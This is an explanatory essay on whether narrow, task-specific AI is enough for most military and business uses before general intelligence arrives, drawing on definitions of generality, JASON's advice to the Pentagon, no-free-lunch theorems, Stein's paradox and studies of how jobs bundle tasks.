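# Whether narrow AI is enough for most defence and commercial uses before general intelligence arrives

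## What narrow, general and adequate mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems differ in how many kinds of task they can do. A narrow, or task-specific, system is built and tested for a single task or a small fixed set of tasks. An army might use one on board a reconnaissance drone to mark vehicles in the video, and a bank might use another to score every card payment for fraud risk. Neither system could do the other's task or an unrelated one, such as writing an email.

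A general-purpose model is a single trained model, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini, that people can use for many different tasks. A military headquarters can use one to translate captured documents and draft a supply plan. An insurer can use the same model to answer customers, compare contracts and write software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines general-purpose AI by contrast with systems that specialise in one function or domain. A recital of the EU's AI Act, quoted by Open Future (2025), similarly bases the definition on generality and on "the capability to competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks".

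A common claim is that narrow systems are enough for most defence and commercial uses until the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Whether that is true depends a good deal on what "narrow", "enough" and "arrival" mean, and people who argue about it often use these words differently.

### Generality comes in degrees

There is no sharp line between narrow and general AI. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) propose a five-level scale of generality, plus a level zero for systems that can do no task. None of the four systems they rated reached the top two levels.

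| Level | What a system at this level can do | Systems rated at this level in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| G.1 | Master one specific task, with no transfer even to closely related ones | AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go |
| G.2 | Master a set of closely related tasks | Waymo's driverless car |
| G.3 | Work across several domains that call for different cognitive abilities | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
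| G.4 | Work across the majority of human cognitive domains | None |
| G.5 | Do the entire range of human cognitive tasks | None |

Breadth is separate from autonomy and skill, so a narrow system may need little supervision and may be very good at its task. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate the Waymo car above Claude 3.5 Sonnet on their separate autonomy scale, although the car can only drive. Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models (models that learn from huge amounts of text) were general but barely articulate.

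Another way to measure generality is to count the tasks that outside users can ask a system to perform. *A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) treats a system as general if that number is large, regardless of what happens inside it. By this measure, a model with trillions of parameters that only recommends videos is specialised, just as a large firm is specialised if it sells one service, however much accounting and hiring it does.

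They choose to count requests after criticising two alternatives. The first is to count a system's purposes, but these are hard to define. The purpose of a model that translates messages on a social network could be "social media", "translation" or "predicting the next word". The second is to use revenue. According to a leaked document, OpenAI and Microsoft privately treated a system as general once it earned hundreds of billions of dollars. El-Mhamdi and colleagues remark that by this measure, the asset manager BlackRock's Aladdin software would probably be more general than any language model. They concede that counting requests is not fully rigorous either. A chat window is a single function, but people can type nearly anything into it.

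Regulators wanted a definition that was quicker to apply. The European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) classes a model as general-purpose if its developers used more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train it and it can generate language, or images or video from text. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), the Commission excludes models that only transcribe speech, sharpen images, forecast weather or play games, even if they exceed that threshold.

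The definitions give different results for borderline systems. Bengio and colleagues count AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, as general-purpose because researchers can adapt such models to many tasks in biology. It fails the Commission's test because it doesn't produce language, images or video. The drone software and the fraud filter are narrow under all of these definitions.

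### Trained for one task, confined to one task, or free to act

A model becomes a usable system only after somebody connects it to other software, such as a user interface and filters on its inputs and outputs. Much of the confusion about narrow AI comes from treating models and systems as the same thing.

A company that wants to process its suppliers' invoices could train a small model only on invoices. The model would extract the supplier, amount and due date from each scanned page, and would have no other abilities.

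It could instead take a general-purpose model and wrap it in software that feeds it one invoice at a time, always with the same instruction, and accepts only those three fields in return. From the outside, this system looks just like the small model, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues would count both as specialised. But here the surrounding software imposes the restriction. The model itself can still write poems or computer code, and an engineer can change what the system does by changing that software.

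Or the company could give a general-purpose model access to its mailbox, contracts and bank account, and tell it to keep the suppliers paid. The model would then be acting as an agent, an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal. It might open a contract, find that the price on an invoice is wrong, write to the supplier and hold back the payment, without anyone having specified those steps beforehand. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) reports no widely accepted definition of the term, and compares OpenAI's ("systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf") with Anthropic's, which stresses that the model directs its own process and use of tools. The relevant difference from narrow systems is that an agent is free to choose its own steps.

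A firm that reports that "narrow AI" meets its needs may therefore be using either the small invoice model or the confined general model, and evidence about one may not apply to the other.

The software around a model can also change how well it performs. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI system can work out the goals and rules of unfamiliar environments without instructions. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with the organisers' standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next.

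### Adequate by which measure?

Most of the confusion in this question comes from the word "enough". A system can be adequate because it meets a fixed standard, because it works better than whatever people would otherwise use, or because it holds up against a rival's system. A system can easily pass one of these tests and fail another.

In an invented example, the drone software finds 90 of every 100 vehicles in the video. The army's acceptance rules require 95, so the software is inadequate by that fixed standard. Without it, two tired analysts watch the screens and find 75, so the software is a clear improvement over the available alternative. Then the opposing army fields software that finds 97 and reports them sooner, which lets that army's artillery fire first. Compared with this rival, the first army's software is inadequate, though its code hasn't changed.

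Businesses also face the rival problem. A bank's fraud filter may satisfy the regulator and outperform the bank's human reviewers, but the bank can still lose money if other banks install better filters, because fraudsters will move to the bank that is easiest to cheat. A system that is adequate in this sense can stop being adequate without warning, so it has to be reassessed whenever the other side improves.

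Someone still has to decide what success rate counts as adequate. *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that GPT-6 Astra can work independently for about 12 hours if the user accepts a 50% success rate, but for only 70 minutes if the user wants 80%. An office that checks every draft anyway might accept the lower rate, but a weapons crew could hardly accept either. Bengio and colleagues concluded, on evidence from before December 2025, that developers could lower the failure rates of general-purpose systems, but not to the level that many high-stakes settings require.

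So nobody can say whether narrow AI is enough without specifying the task, the measure of adequacy and, if the standard is fixed, the number that meets it.

### Training data, operating conditions and distribution shift

Most narrow systems in use today, and all the leading general-purpose models, are built with machine learning, in which developers supply examples, called training data, instead of writing rules for the task. For the drone software, the training data might be a million video frames in which people have outlined every vehicle. The model predicts where the vehicles are, an algorithm compares the prediction with the outlines and slightly adjusts the strength of the model's internal connections, and the cycle repeats until the predictions are good. The finished model is a set of connection strengths that worked on the training data, and developers hope it will work on similar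 examples.

It is hard to say how closely the cases a system meets in use must resemble those in its training data. Operating conditions are the range of inputs and circumstances for which developers built and tested a system. For a drone that identifies vehicles, they might be daylight, clear weather, a height of 300 to 600 metres, and the vehicle types in its catalogue. Distribution shift is any change that makes the cases a system meets in use differ from those in its training data. For example, snow falls, and vehicles that stood out against brown earth now sit under white covers. Or a commander sends the drone to a country where farmers' tractors look like armoured cars from above. Opponents cause some shifts, as when soldiers put up nets and decoys or fraudsters learn which payments escape detection.

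Developers usually test a model by setting aside part of their data and measuring its accuracy on that part. This does not show how well the model works in conditions missing from the data. If all the footage comes from summer, the test footage does too, so a score of 98% does not measure the model's accuracy in January.

General-purpose models have a milder form of the same weakness. Their training data cover far more of the world, so fewer cases are new to them. But Bengio and colleagues report that these models do worse in languages that are less common in the data, and struggle with unfamiliar interfaces and unusual problems. The researchers also describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a general-purpose system will be in practice.

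### Whether general intelligence has already arrived

The claim that narrow systems will be enough "before general intelligence arrives" assumes that it has not arrived yet, which is disputed. The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article about military automation that hardly anyone noticed. A few years later, the researcher Shane Legg proposed it anew as a book title, as Huxiu recounts.

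In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and two colleagues at the University of California San Diego (2026) argue that current large language models already have general intelligence by reasonable standards. In the university's account of the article, Johnson explains that general intelligence requires breadth across several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and strong performance within them. It does not require perfection, mastery of everything, a human-like design or superhuman ability, because no individual person would meet those requirements.

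The four then sort the evidence into tiers, much as one would when judging a person's intelligence. The lowest tier is ordinary conversation, the middle is olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and the highest is scientific breakthroughs that few people ever make. They judge that the leading models had passed the lower two tiers by early 2026. They answer the objection that models make things up by pointing out that people have false memories and biases too. They also reject the objection that models have no body, because Stephen Hawking worked almost entirely through text and synthesised speech.

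After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI that he personally thought "we're there", and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society, an association of researchers in the field, observed that neither man had given a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists.

Other researchers who have spent decades on the subject disagree. Joscha Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to consume the entire internet first. Ben Goertzel, who uses Astra, finds that it speeds up his work but lacks a creative spark. Huxiu also published the argument that the dispute would be over if AI had really crossed the threshold, but this is weak because people can agree on every test score and still disagree about a definition.

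Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) would drop the term altogether. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, they argue that human intelligence is itself specialised, so "general, like a human" is a contradiction. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, the best chess player alive, who is bad at chess by the standard of an ordinary computer program. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk have objected that the human brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and within real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They add that a system need not be general to be extremely useful.

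Forecasters assume that AGI still lies ahead, and their dates vary with the definition. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed US national security practitioners, whose median guess for its arrival was 2032.

It is easier to establish what the strongest models can do than what to call them. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that within ten days in November 2026, AI systems proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, and separated major classes of algebraic complexity, while people still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies. The AGI Society lists OpenAI's own results for GPT-6 Astra: 97.6% on the hardest tier of a research mathematics test, 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, and 57.9% on command-line tasks. Performance is also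 uneven outside the laboratory. Huxiu reports that a small San Francisco shop run by an AI alone fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave indiscriminately and lost 62,000 dollars in its first four months.

The date of AGI does very little to help an army or a company choose a system. If Chen and colleagues are right, AGI has already arrived, and the fraud filter works no worse than before. If the median forecast is right, AGI is about six years away, and general-purpose models will keep improving until then. Either way, the useful comparison is between a narrow system and the general-purpose models that exist when the buyer has to choose.

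There are three competing positions on that comparison. The first is that task-specific systems will meet most military and business needs, and that their users lose little without anything broader. The second is that general-purpose models are already needed, because too much of the work is too varied for single-task systems. The third is that armed forces and companies should prefer narrow systems for safety, even where those systems do less.

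## The case that task-specific systems are enough

JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the US government on technical questions, made the case for task-specific systems to the Defense Department in *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). In its request for the study, the department had written that it had to develop the science of AGI because existing robots and vehicles worked reasonably well in structured settings but coped badly with the open, uncertain environments that were critical to its work.

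### JASON's advice to the Pentagon

JASON disagreed, describing AI as a field organised around specific tasks and AGI as a small research area within it that was better known than its size and results justified. When the department asked whether researchers had made the breakthroughs that general intelligence would require, JASON answered "Generally speaking, no". It said recent progress was enormous but had come in individual domains.

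The Pentagon's own plans were the first reason to think task-specific systems would be enough. Its "Third Offset Strategy" for keeping a lead over near-equal adversaries had five main elements: learning systems that react faster than people, joint decisions by people and machines, technical aids for soldiers in combat, cooperation between crewed and uncrewed vehicles, and autonomous weapons that keep working under cyber and electronic attack. JASON judged that AI, as researchers then understood it, would supply technology for all five, and that none depended on future advances in AGI. The navy's Sea Hunter, a 130-foot uncrewed ship for tracking quiet submarines, was autonomous only in the sense that it automatically followed complicated rules in response to complicated sensor data. JASON did not consider it even a small step towards a machine that sets its own goals.

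The second reason was that special-purpose machines kept doing tasks that people had said only general intelligence could do. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 with modest chess expertise and a huge amount of fast search. The *New York Times* then predicted that a computer victory over a human Go champion would be a sign that AI was becoming as good as real intelligence. AlphaGo won in 2016 using neural networks, search and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from a score), without any breakthrough in general cognition.

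JASON concluded that AI would be part of most future military systems, but that AGI was "at most a small part of AI's relevance to the DoD mission". It recommended a modest budget for AGI research and significant support for AI that helps people do their jobs. It also wanted the department to label its own large datasets for researchers and to look for uses of AI in small embedded devices.

JASON gave this advice as an outside group that saw only unclassified basic research and was briefed mostly by academics. Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists told Motherboard, in *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity*, that JASON's reports do not set policy, although they are often influential. But the advice matched expert opinion at the time. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019) reported general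 agreement that AGI was many decades away. It also reported that the Pentagon's unclassified spending on AI had grown from just over $600 million in the 2016 fiscal year to $927 million in 2020. Some politicians now take AGI more seriously. An amendment filed in the U.S. House of Representatives in June 2026 would have the Pentagon set up an "AGI Preparedness Initiative".

JASON's argument is weaker today because it considered only two options, task-specific AI and a hypothetical AGI. General-purpose models have since become a third. The Pentagon might need them even if it can do without AGI, so showing that it doesn't need AGI is no longer enough to show that narrow systems will do.

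JASON printed a photograph of a street musician and noted that no machine at the time could discuss whether a passer-by was about to put money in the musician's bag. It thought that a large enough dataset of human activities might one day make this possible. General-purpose models can now discuss such pictures because their developers trained them on very broad data instead of building a system for street scenes.

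### The argument since general-purpose models appeared

More recent versions of the argument must address this third option. *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, welcomed the absence of AGI from the White House's AI Action Plan. CNAS considers the term arbitrary, poorly defined and irrelevant to the main questions of national AI policy. In its view, the US lacks careful, evidence-based plans for using AI, and alarm about imminent AGI mostly brings the AI companies more users, data and revenue.

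This is a good argument against waiting for AGI, but not really an argument for narrow systems, because a commander who fully accepts it could still order a general-purpose model that is already available.

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, argue for specialisation. They say AI need not be general to be useful, and they draw an analogy from ecology, where a generalist organism has traits that suit several environments but never the ideal combination for any one of them. They argue that markets select in a similar way, and they expect buyers to abandon AI that is too expensive, unreliable or inaccurate in the buyer's domain.

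An obvious objection is the "bitter lesson", computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that methods that use more computing power tend to beat methods built on human knowledge of a domain. Goldfeder and colleagues accept Sutton's observation. They expect that developers will need to know less and less about proteins to build a system that predicts how proteins fold, but that the system will still benefit from working only on proteins.

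However, they want something a little different from a stock of fixed narrow systems. They propose "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" as the field's goal and measure it by how quickly a system learns new tasks. This difference would matter to an army whose opponent changes its drones every month. A specialised system might be enough for the army today, but it also needs something that can produce a new one in time for next month's drones.

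### No free lunch

Supporters of specialisation often cite a set of mathematical results called the "no free lunch" theorems. A small example illustrates the best-known one, which David Wolpert proved in 1996. Suppose a bank receives three kinds of payment, A, B and C, and each kind is either honest or fraudulent, so there are eight possible combinations. The bank's data show that A is honest and B is fraudulent, which leaves two combinations, one where C is honest and one where C is fraudulent. Whatever a learning algorithm predicts about C, it will be right in one and wrong in the other.

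The same holds for any number of unseen cases. If every possible labelling of the cases is equally likely, every learning algorithm averages 50% accuracy on cases outside its training data. This includes an algorithm that always predicts the opposite of what the evidence suggests.

Goldfeder and colleagues conclude from this that no general-purpose algorithm is best for every problem, and that an algorithm outperforms others by fitting its target problem. The first conclusion is right, and it counts against defining AGI as the ability to do literally anything. But the theorem doesn't favour specialised algorithms, because one designed only to detect fraud also averages 50% over all possible problems.

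The bigger difficulty is that the average covers all possible datasets, and nearly all of them are noise, as Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) point out in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. They use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string of data. A million ones in a row have low complexity, because a very short program can print them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity, because no program can do much better than list them. The share of n-bit strings that a program can shorten by k bits or more is at most 2^(1−k), or about one in a million for k = 21. The average therefore consists almost entirely of results on data from which no algorithm could learn anything.

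Real data are much more regular, and very different subjects share some of the regularities. Goldblum and colleagues took tables on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, rearranged the entries into images, and fed them to neural networks designed for computer vision. Although the tables had no spatial structure, the networks fitted the correct labels better than random ones, and the researchers proved limits on the networks' error that accounted for most of their measured performance. So a new domain doesn't always need a new kind of learner. The experiment doesn't show whether a model designed for airline delays would predict them better.

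*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) contains a mathematical argument for the same conclusion. If simple problems count for more in the average than complicated ones, some algorithms do better than others overall, and there is a free lunch after all. (The algorithms with the best guarantees are ideal ones that a real computer could only approximate.)

*Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020) gives a stronger theorem that doesn't depend on averages: every learner has tasks on which it fails while other learners succeed. This rules out a perfect universal learner, but it doesn't favour narrow ones. The paper also remarks that if a machine misses some pattern, another can always be built that finds that pattern and everything the first could, which makes the broader machine the better one in this case.

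Goldfeder and colleagues also argue from limited resources. They present this as another way of stating the theorem, but it is a separate argument. If a developer spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks, each task's share approaches zero, so a developer who concentrates on a few tasks will do better. That is true, but no developer is trying to sell a model for infinitely many tasks. The argument also assumes that effort spent on one task is lost to the others, but a model that learns to read English in order to check contracts can use the same skill on repair manuals.

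JASON advised the Pentagon to take existing image-recognition networks trained on everyday photographs, keep most of their layers fixed, and retrain only the last few on military targets. This works because the early layers detect features that are useful in almost any image. The finished target recogniser would be narrow, but most of its ability would come from the broader training.

### Negative transfer and routing

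Training one model on several tasks can also cause negative transfer, where training on one task makes the model worse at another. Suppose a model has a single adjustable number, w, and its error is (w − 1)² on task A and (w + 1)² on task B. With a separate model for each task, w would be 1 for A and −1 for B, and both errors would be zero. A single model trained on both tasks has a total error of 2w² + 2, which is lowest at w = 0, where the error on each task is 1.

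If the shared model has a second adjustable number, it can use one for each task and the conflict disappears. Negative transfer therefore depends on how strongly the tasks conflict and on the model's capacity, which makes it a more serious concern for a small model on a drone's chip than for a huge model in a data centre. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share a structure. Their source for negative transfer is a 2017 survey that predates today's large general-purpose models, so a buyer cannot use it to judge how much negative transfer affects them.

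Some large models contain many sub-networks, or "experts", and a small component called a router sends each piece of input to only a few of them. Goldfeder and colleagues see this design as further support for task-specific systems, because they regard it as an admission that using all the parameters for everything doesn't work well. That may be part of the reason for the design, but routing also saves computing power, because most of the model stays idle at any moment.

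Specialisation inside a model doesn't mean that buyers need separate systems. Developers train the router and the experts together, and the user gets one model that accepts any request. Goldfeder and colleagues expect an AI that both folds laundry and predicts protein structures to be worse at the second task than a specialist such as AlphaFold, unless it specialises internally, for example by routing. This is a large exception because it allows a general-purpose model to match the specialist by using a specialised part of its own.

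### Division of labour

El-Mhamdi and colleagues begin their economic argument for specialised AI with Adam Smith's pin factory, which divided pin-making into eighteen operations and so produced far more pins. They observe that the usual complaints about extreme specialisation, such as boredom, loss of meaning and damage to mental health, concern human workers. Software doesn't get bored, so they think the case for specialising it is stronger than for specialising people.

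Some of the gains Adam Smith attributed to specialisation don't carry over to software. Part of his pin factory's advantage was that workers lost less time between operations, but a general-purpose model loses hardly any time when it goes from an invoice to a contract. Smith also noted that specialisation is worthwhile only if the market is large enough. A company may process a million invoices a year but handle only one customs dispute, and nobody will build a system for that dispute.

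El-Mhamdi and colleagues also use David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage, according to which a producer can be worth employing even when another is better at everything. Suppose that in one hour a general-purpose model can review 10 contracts or process 100 invoices, while a small invoice model can process only 50 invoices. If the general-purpose model processes 50 invoices itself, it has only half an hour left and can review 5 contracts. If the small model processes those invoices, the general-purpose model can review all 10 contracts.

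The comparative advantage argument depends on the general-purpose model's time being scarce. Ricardo was writing about countries, which can't be duplicated, but a company can usually rent a second copy of a model. It can then use whichever system processes an invoice more cheaply at the required quality. That will often be the small model, because it needs less computing power. The argument therefore still holds as a claim about cost. It supports using both kinds of system, since the general-purpose model would still handle the contracts.

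El-Mhamdi and colleagues also report a counterargument from economics. Firms often handle several stages of production themselves instead of buying from specialised suppliers, especially when it is hard to specify in a contract exactly what the supplier must deliver. A chain of narrow AI systems has a similar problem, because someone has to specify what each system passes to the next. That is easy for the three fields of an invoice, but El-Mhamdi and colleagues concede that tasks such as drafting emails and translating are extremely hard to specify. People commonly use general-purpose models for these tasks.

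### Stein's paradox

The strongest statistical argument on the other side comes from a result that the statistician Charles Stein discovered in the 1950s. Suppose an analyst wants to estimate ten unknown averages and has one noisy measurement of each. The averages can be unrelated, such as the repair time of a tank, the price of wheat and the number of calls to a helpline. Each measurement follows a bell curve around its true average and, once put on a common scale, has a variance of 1.

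The obvious method is to treat the ten problems separately and use each measurement as the estimate. The expected squared error is then 1 for each average, or 10 in total. Stein and Willard James found a formula that does better. For d averages and measurements x₁ to x_d, it is:

estimate of average i = (1 − (d − 2) / S) × xᵢ, where S = x₁² + x₂² + … + x_d²

The formula usually pulls every measurement towards zero, and the size of the pull depends on all the measurements together. If d is at least 3, the expected total error is lower than with separate estimates, whatever the true averages are. It is:

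expected total error = d − (d − 2)² × (the expected value of 1/S)

If all the true averages are zero, the expected value of 1/S is 1/(d − 2), so the total is d − (d − 2) = 2. For ten averages, the combined method has an expected error of 2, compared with 10 for separate estimates.

This seems to count strongly against specialists, since ten of them, each using only its own data, do worse than one method that uses all the data. El-Mhamdi and colleagues treat the paradox as part of the theoretical background to "scaling laws", the finding that models improve as developers train them on more data of all kinds. However, the comparison between ten averages and a large neural network is only an analogy, and the result has two limits that matter here.

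The figure of 2 is the best case. The gain shrinks as the true averages move away from zero, and almost vanishes when they are very far from it. The analyst can pull the estimates towards a different point, but the gain is large only if the true values are close to that point. Combining tasks is guaranteed to help a little, but it helps a lot only if the tasks have something in common.

The other limit is that the guarantee covers the total error, so a single estimate can get worse. Suppose the first true average is 5 and the other nine are zero. The first measurement happens to be exactly 5, and the squares of the other nine add up to 9. Then S is 34, and the formula multiplies every measurement by about 0.76. The total squared error falls from 9 to about 6.6, but the first estimate drops from the correct value of 5 to 3.8. Here the formula helps someone who is responsible for all ten averages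 but hurts someone who cares only about the first. A crew that depends on one vehicle detector is in the second position.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues give two answers to the paradox. They point out that it concerns only how much information the data contain and ignores the computation required, which may be much greater for a general system. They compare this to science, where researchers have formed specialised communities even though all knowledge might in principle be relevant to everyone. The formula itself takes almost no computation, so this objection applies only when the general system is a large model.

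Their second answer is that the paradox assumes honest data. If one system learns from everybody's data, an attacker who plants false examples in one part can affect its behaviour elsewhere, which is called data poisoning. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite recommendation systems, which learn from the behaviour of similar users and so gave fake accounts an enormous influence on what billions of people see. Systems that pool data do have this weakness, but the formula is fairly resistant to it, because a wildly false measurement makes S so large that the other estimates go back to roughly what they would have been separately.

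### Which claims survive

It is easy to defend the claim that a system can be very useful without being general, as well as CNAS's advice not to plan around AGI. There are also sound reasons, including negative transfer and the cost of computing, to expect a specialist system to do well when its task is well defined, is common enough to repay the cost of development, and must run on small hardware. But no theorem shows that a specialist will beat a general-purpose model on a particular real task, so the only way to find out is to measure their performance.

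The claim that narrow systems are enough for *most* uses is harder to defend, and JASON itself gave some of the reasons. It warned that a system that meets 80% of a need may satisfy a business, but many military uses also require the other 20%. It gave the example of a convoy in which only the first truck has a driver and the rest follow automatically. This would work on a highway, but the traffic lights might change when only half the convoy has passed, a truck might get a flat tyre, or the driver might take a wrong turn and have to reverse the whole column. JASON expected autonomous ground vehicles to take at least a decade of difficult work, and it considered neural networks in general immature in reliability, maintainability and resistance to attack.

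These weaknesses don't automatically favour general-purpose models, which are neural networks too. But the weaknesses do show that the answer depends on whether one counts hours or completed journeys. A narrow system can follow the truck in front, which takes up nearly all of the convoy's hours. To complete the journey, the system or someone with it must also be able to deal with the flat tyre.

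## The case that general-purpose models are needed now

People who think that armed forces and companies already need general-purpose models believe that most jobs are full of tasks nobody would build a separate AI system for, such as a convoy driver changing a flat tyre. They also argue that building and buying a system for every task takes too long, that advances in AI may soon make whatever a buyer orders today outdated, and that rivals won't wait.

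### Jobs are bundles of tasks

The National Academies' *The Work of the Intelligence Analyst* (2019) describes what nearly all US intelligence analysts do, whatever their subject. They keep a list of open questions, search for new information, filter it, read what remains, judge how reliable and important it is, and catalogue it. They often repeat steps, and many talk to colleagues throughout.

Suppose an analyst follows an armoured brigade, and drone video shows forty of its vehicles leaving base. A narrow system can mark and count the vehicles, but the analyst has to work out what they are doing. She checks whether the roads ahead are passable and whether a religious holiday explains the movement. She compares the movement with last week's report of a meeting of commanders, asks a colleague whether that report's source is reliable, and considers whether the enemy wanted the drone to see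 the column. Then she writes three paragraphs for her own commander and asks for pictures of a fuel depot.

If watching video takes up three hours of her eight-hour day, a perfect and instant vehicle detector still leaves five hours of work, so she can do at most 1.6 times as much. Computer engineers call the general rule Amdahl's law:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of total time a task takes, and s is how many times faster the task becomes. Even if s is infinite, the overall speed-up can't exceed 1/(1 − p). A general-purpose model could also help her search, read, catalogue and draft. If those activities fill four of the remaining five hours and the model halves them, the day's work takes three hours.

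The Pentagon ran into this limit with Project Maven, which began in 2017 and used image-recognition models to find objects in drone video. Some analysts were spending sixteen hours a day watching such video, so the task was well suited to a narrow system. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Cameron Stanley (2026) told a House subcommittee that the project's founding idea was "correct but insufficient". The models could search the video, but analysts still had to move between slides, fragmented systems and eight disconnected screens. Stanley runs the Pentagon's AI office and was defending its programmes, but he still acknowledged a shortcoming in its best-known success.

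*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) gives an economic reason why the connections between tasks matter. In the paper's model, a person must check the output of any AI step that stands alone, but if AI does several steps in a row, the person checks only the last output. Checking a long chain therefore takes no more work than checking a short one, though a long chain is more likely to contain a mistake.

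A simplified calculation shows how this works. Suppose AI does three steps, each with a 90% chance of success, and a check takes 20 minutes. If a check finds a mistake, the AI tries again and the person checks again. With a success rate of q, the expected checking time is:

three separate steps: 3 × 20/q minutes
one chain of three steps: 20/q³ minutes

For q = 0.9, this gives about 67 minutes for the separate steps and 27 for the chain. For q = 0.5, it gives 120 and 160, so the chain is worse. The two methods are equal at a success rate of about 58%. (The calculation assumes that every new attempt has the same chance of success, which is generous, because an AI that misreads a document once will often misread it again.)

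Better AI changes little about how a firm organises its work until it crosses the threshold, when the firm can suddenly hand over whole sequences of steps, including some that a person would do better in isolation. Demirer and colleagues compared their model with data on how people use Anthropic's AI, and found that a step is more likely to go to AI when AI also does the neighbouring steps. Workflows use AI less when the steps suited to it are far apart. A language model supplied the order of the tasks in one of their two datasets, but the other used sequences documented by practitioners and showed the same pattern.

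A company can chain three narrow systems to process invoices, but an analyst's notes are too varied to pass between systems in fixed fields, so general-purpose models have an advantage there.

The bundle argument also has a good reply. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) distinguishes jobs by how costly it is to separate one task from the rest. When the cost is low (a weak bundle), AI can take over a task and leave the person a narrower job. When it is high (a strong bundle), AI improves the work but the person stays. Neither case strictly requires a general-purpose model, because a narrow system can do the separable task in the first and the person can do the connecting work in the second.

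Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance gives radiology as an example of a strong bundle, a job whose tasks are hard to separate. As well as reading scans, radiologists talk to patients, consult surgeons and decide hard cases. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, warned in 2016 that AI would displace radiologists, but radiology is now among the highest-paid medical specialties and is hiring at record levels.

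Current general-purpose models also do not take over whole jobs. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) calls it totally wrong to think that a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work, because such models lack basic learning abilities. He concedes this even though he expects AI to overtake human experts within a few years.

Maven addressed the problem mostly by improving the tools around its models. Engineers worked alongside the analysts, studied how they made decisions, and built a shared display. Ordinary software can therefore do some of the connecting work, and people can do the rest. The bundle argument is still right that a narrow model rarely finishes a job by itself. A general-purpose model becomes hard to replace when the connections change from day to day, as the analyst's do, because nobody can program them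 in advance.

### A new task without a new dataset

If the brigade moves to another region, the analyst may need to read reports in a different language and sort them into different categories. With a narrow system, somebody then has to collect and label examples, train and test a model, and connect it to the software she uses. Grossman and Goldman (2026), in *From Data to Victory*, compare this to climbing a ladder whose steps are a software project, a data project and a machine-learning project. Any of these projects can fail, and they often do, because the data are poor, the computers are unavailable or the model is never put into use.

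With a general-purpose model, the analyst can describe the new task in a few sentences, perhaps with two or three examples, and start the same morning. Her organisation has already bought the model and connected it to her documents. This makes it practical to use AI for tasks that last a week or concern only one office.

The Pentagon's platform for such models, GenAI.mil, had 1.2 million users by May 2026, and Stanley reported that it had deployed more than 60,000 agents. Uses include searching the US Code to meet legal requirements and answering questions about the law of armed conflict. No department could run 60,000 separate data-collection projects and purchases. But the number of agents does not show how many are useful, how many do nearly the same thing, or how often they are wrong.

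A general-purpose model also saves less work than it appears to, because a user who needs no data to train it still needs data to test it. To be 95% confident that a model fails in fewer than 1% of cases, a tester needs about 300 representative cases in a row without a failure, or about 3,000 for a limit of 0.1%. Somebody has to find those cases and establish the correct answers. This testing is necessary if a unit acts on the output without checking it, but an analyst who reads every translation anyway may be able to skip it.

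Grossman and Goldman object that a better dataset can make up for a smaller model. They report that smaller, specialised models often match or outperform the largest ones, and that some found some of the same critical software flaws as Anthropic's Mythos model in spring 2026. Finding only some flaws is not enough if the job is to find them all. They also note that adapting an existing model, as JASON advised, takes far less computing power than training the original, so a new narrow system can be cheap to build if the data exist.

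High-quality data is often lacking in specialised fields such as warfighting. Grossman and Goldman call this a fundamental limitation of large language models, but it is just as much of a problem for anyone training a narrow system. The Pentagon expects general-purpose models to need help in some regions. Stanley's plan includes regional computing centres that would adapt models to the military equipment of the Indo-Pacific and to local dialects in intercepted communications from the Middle East.

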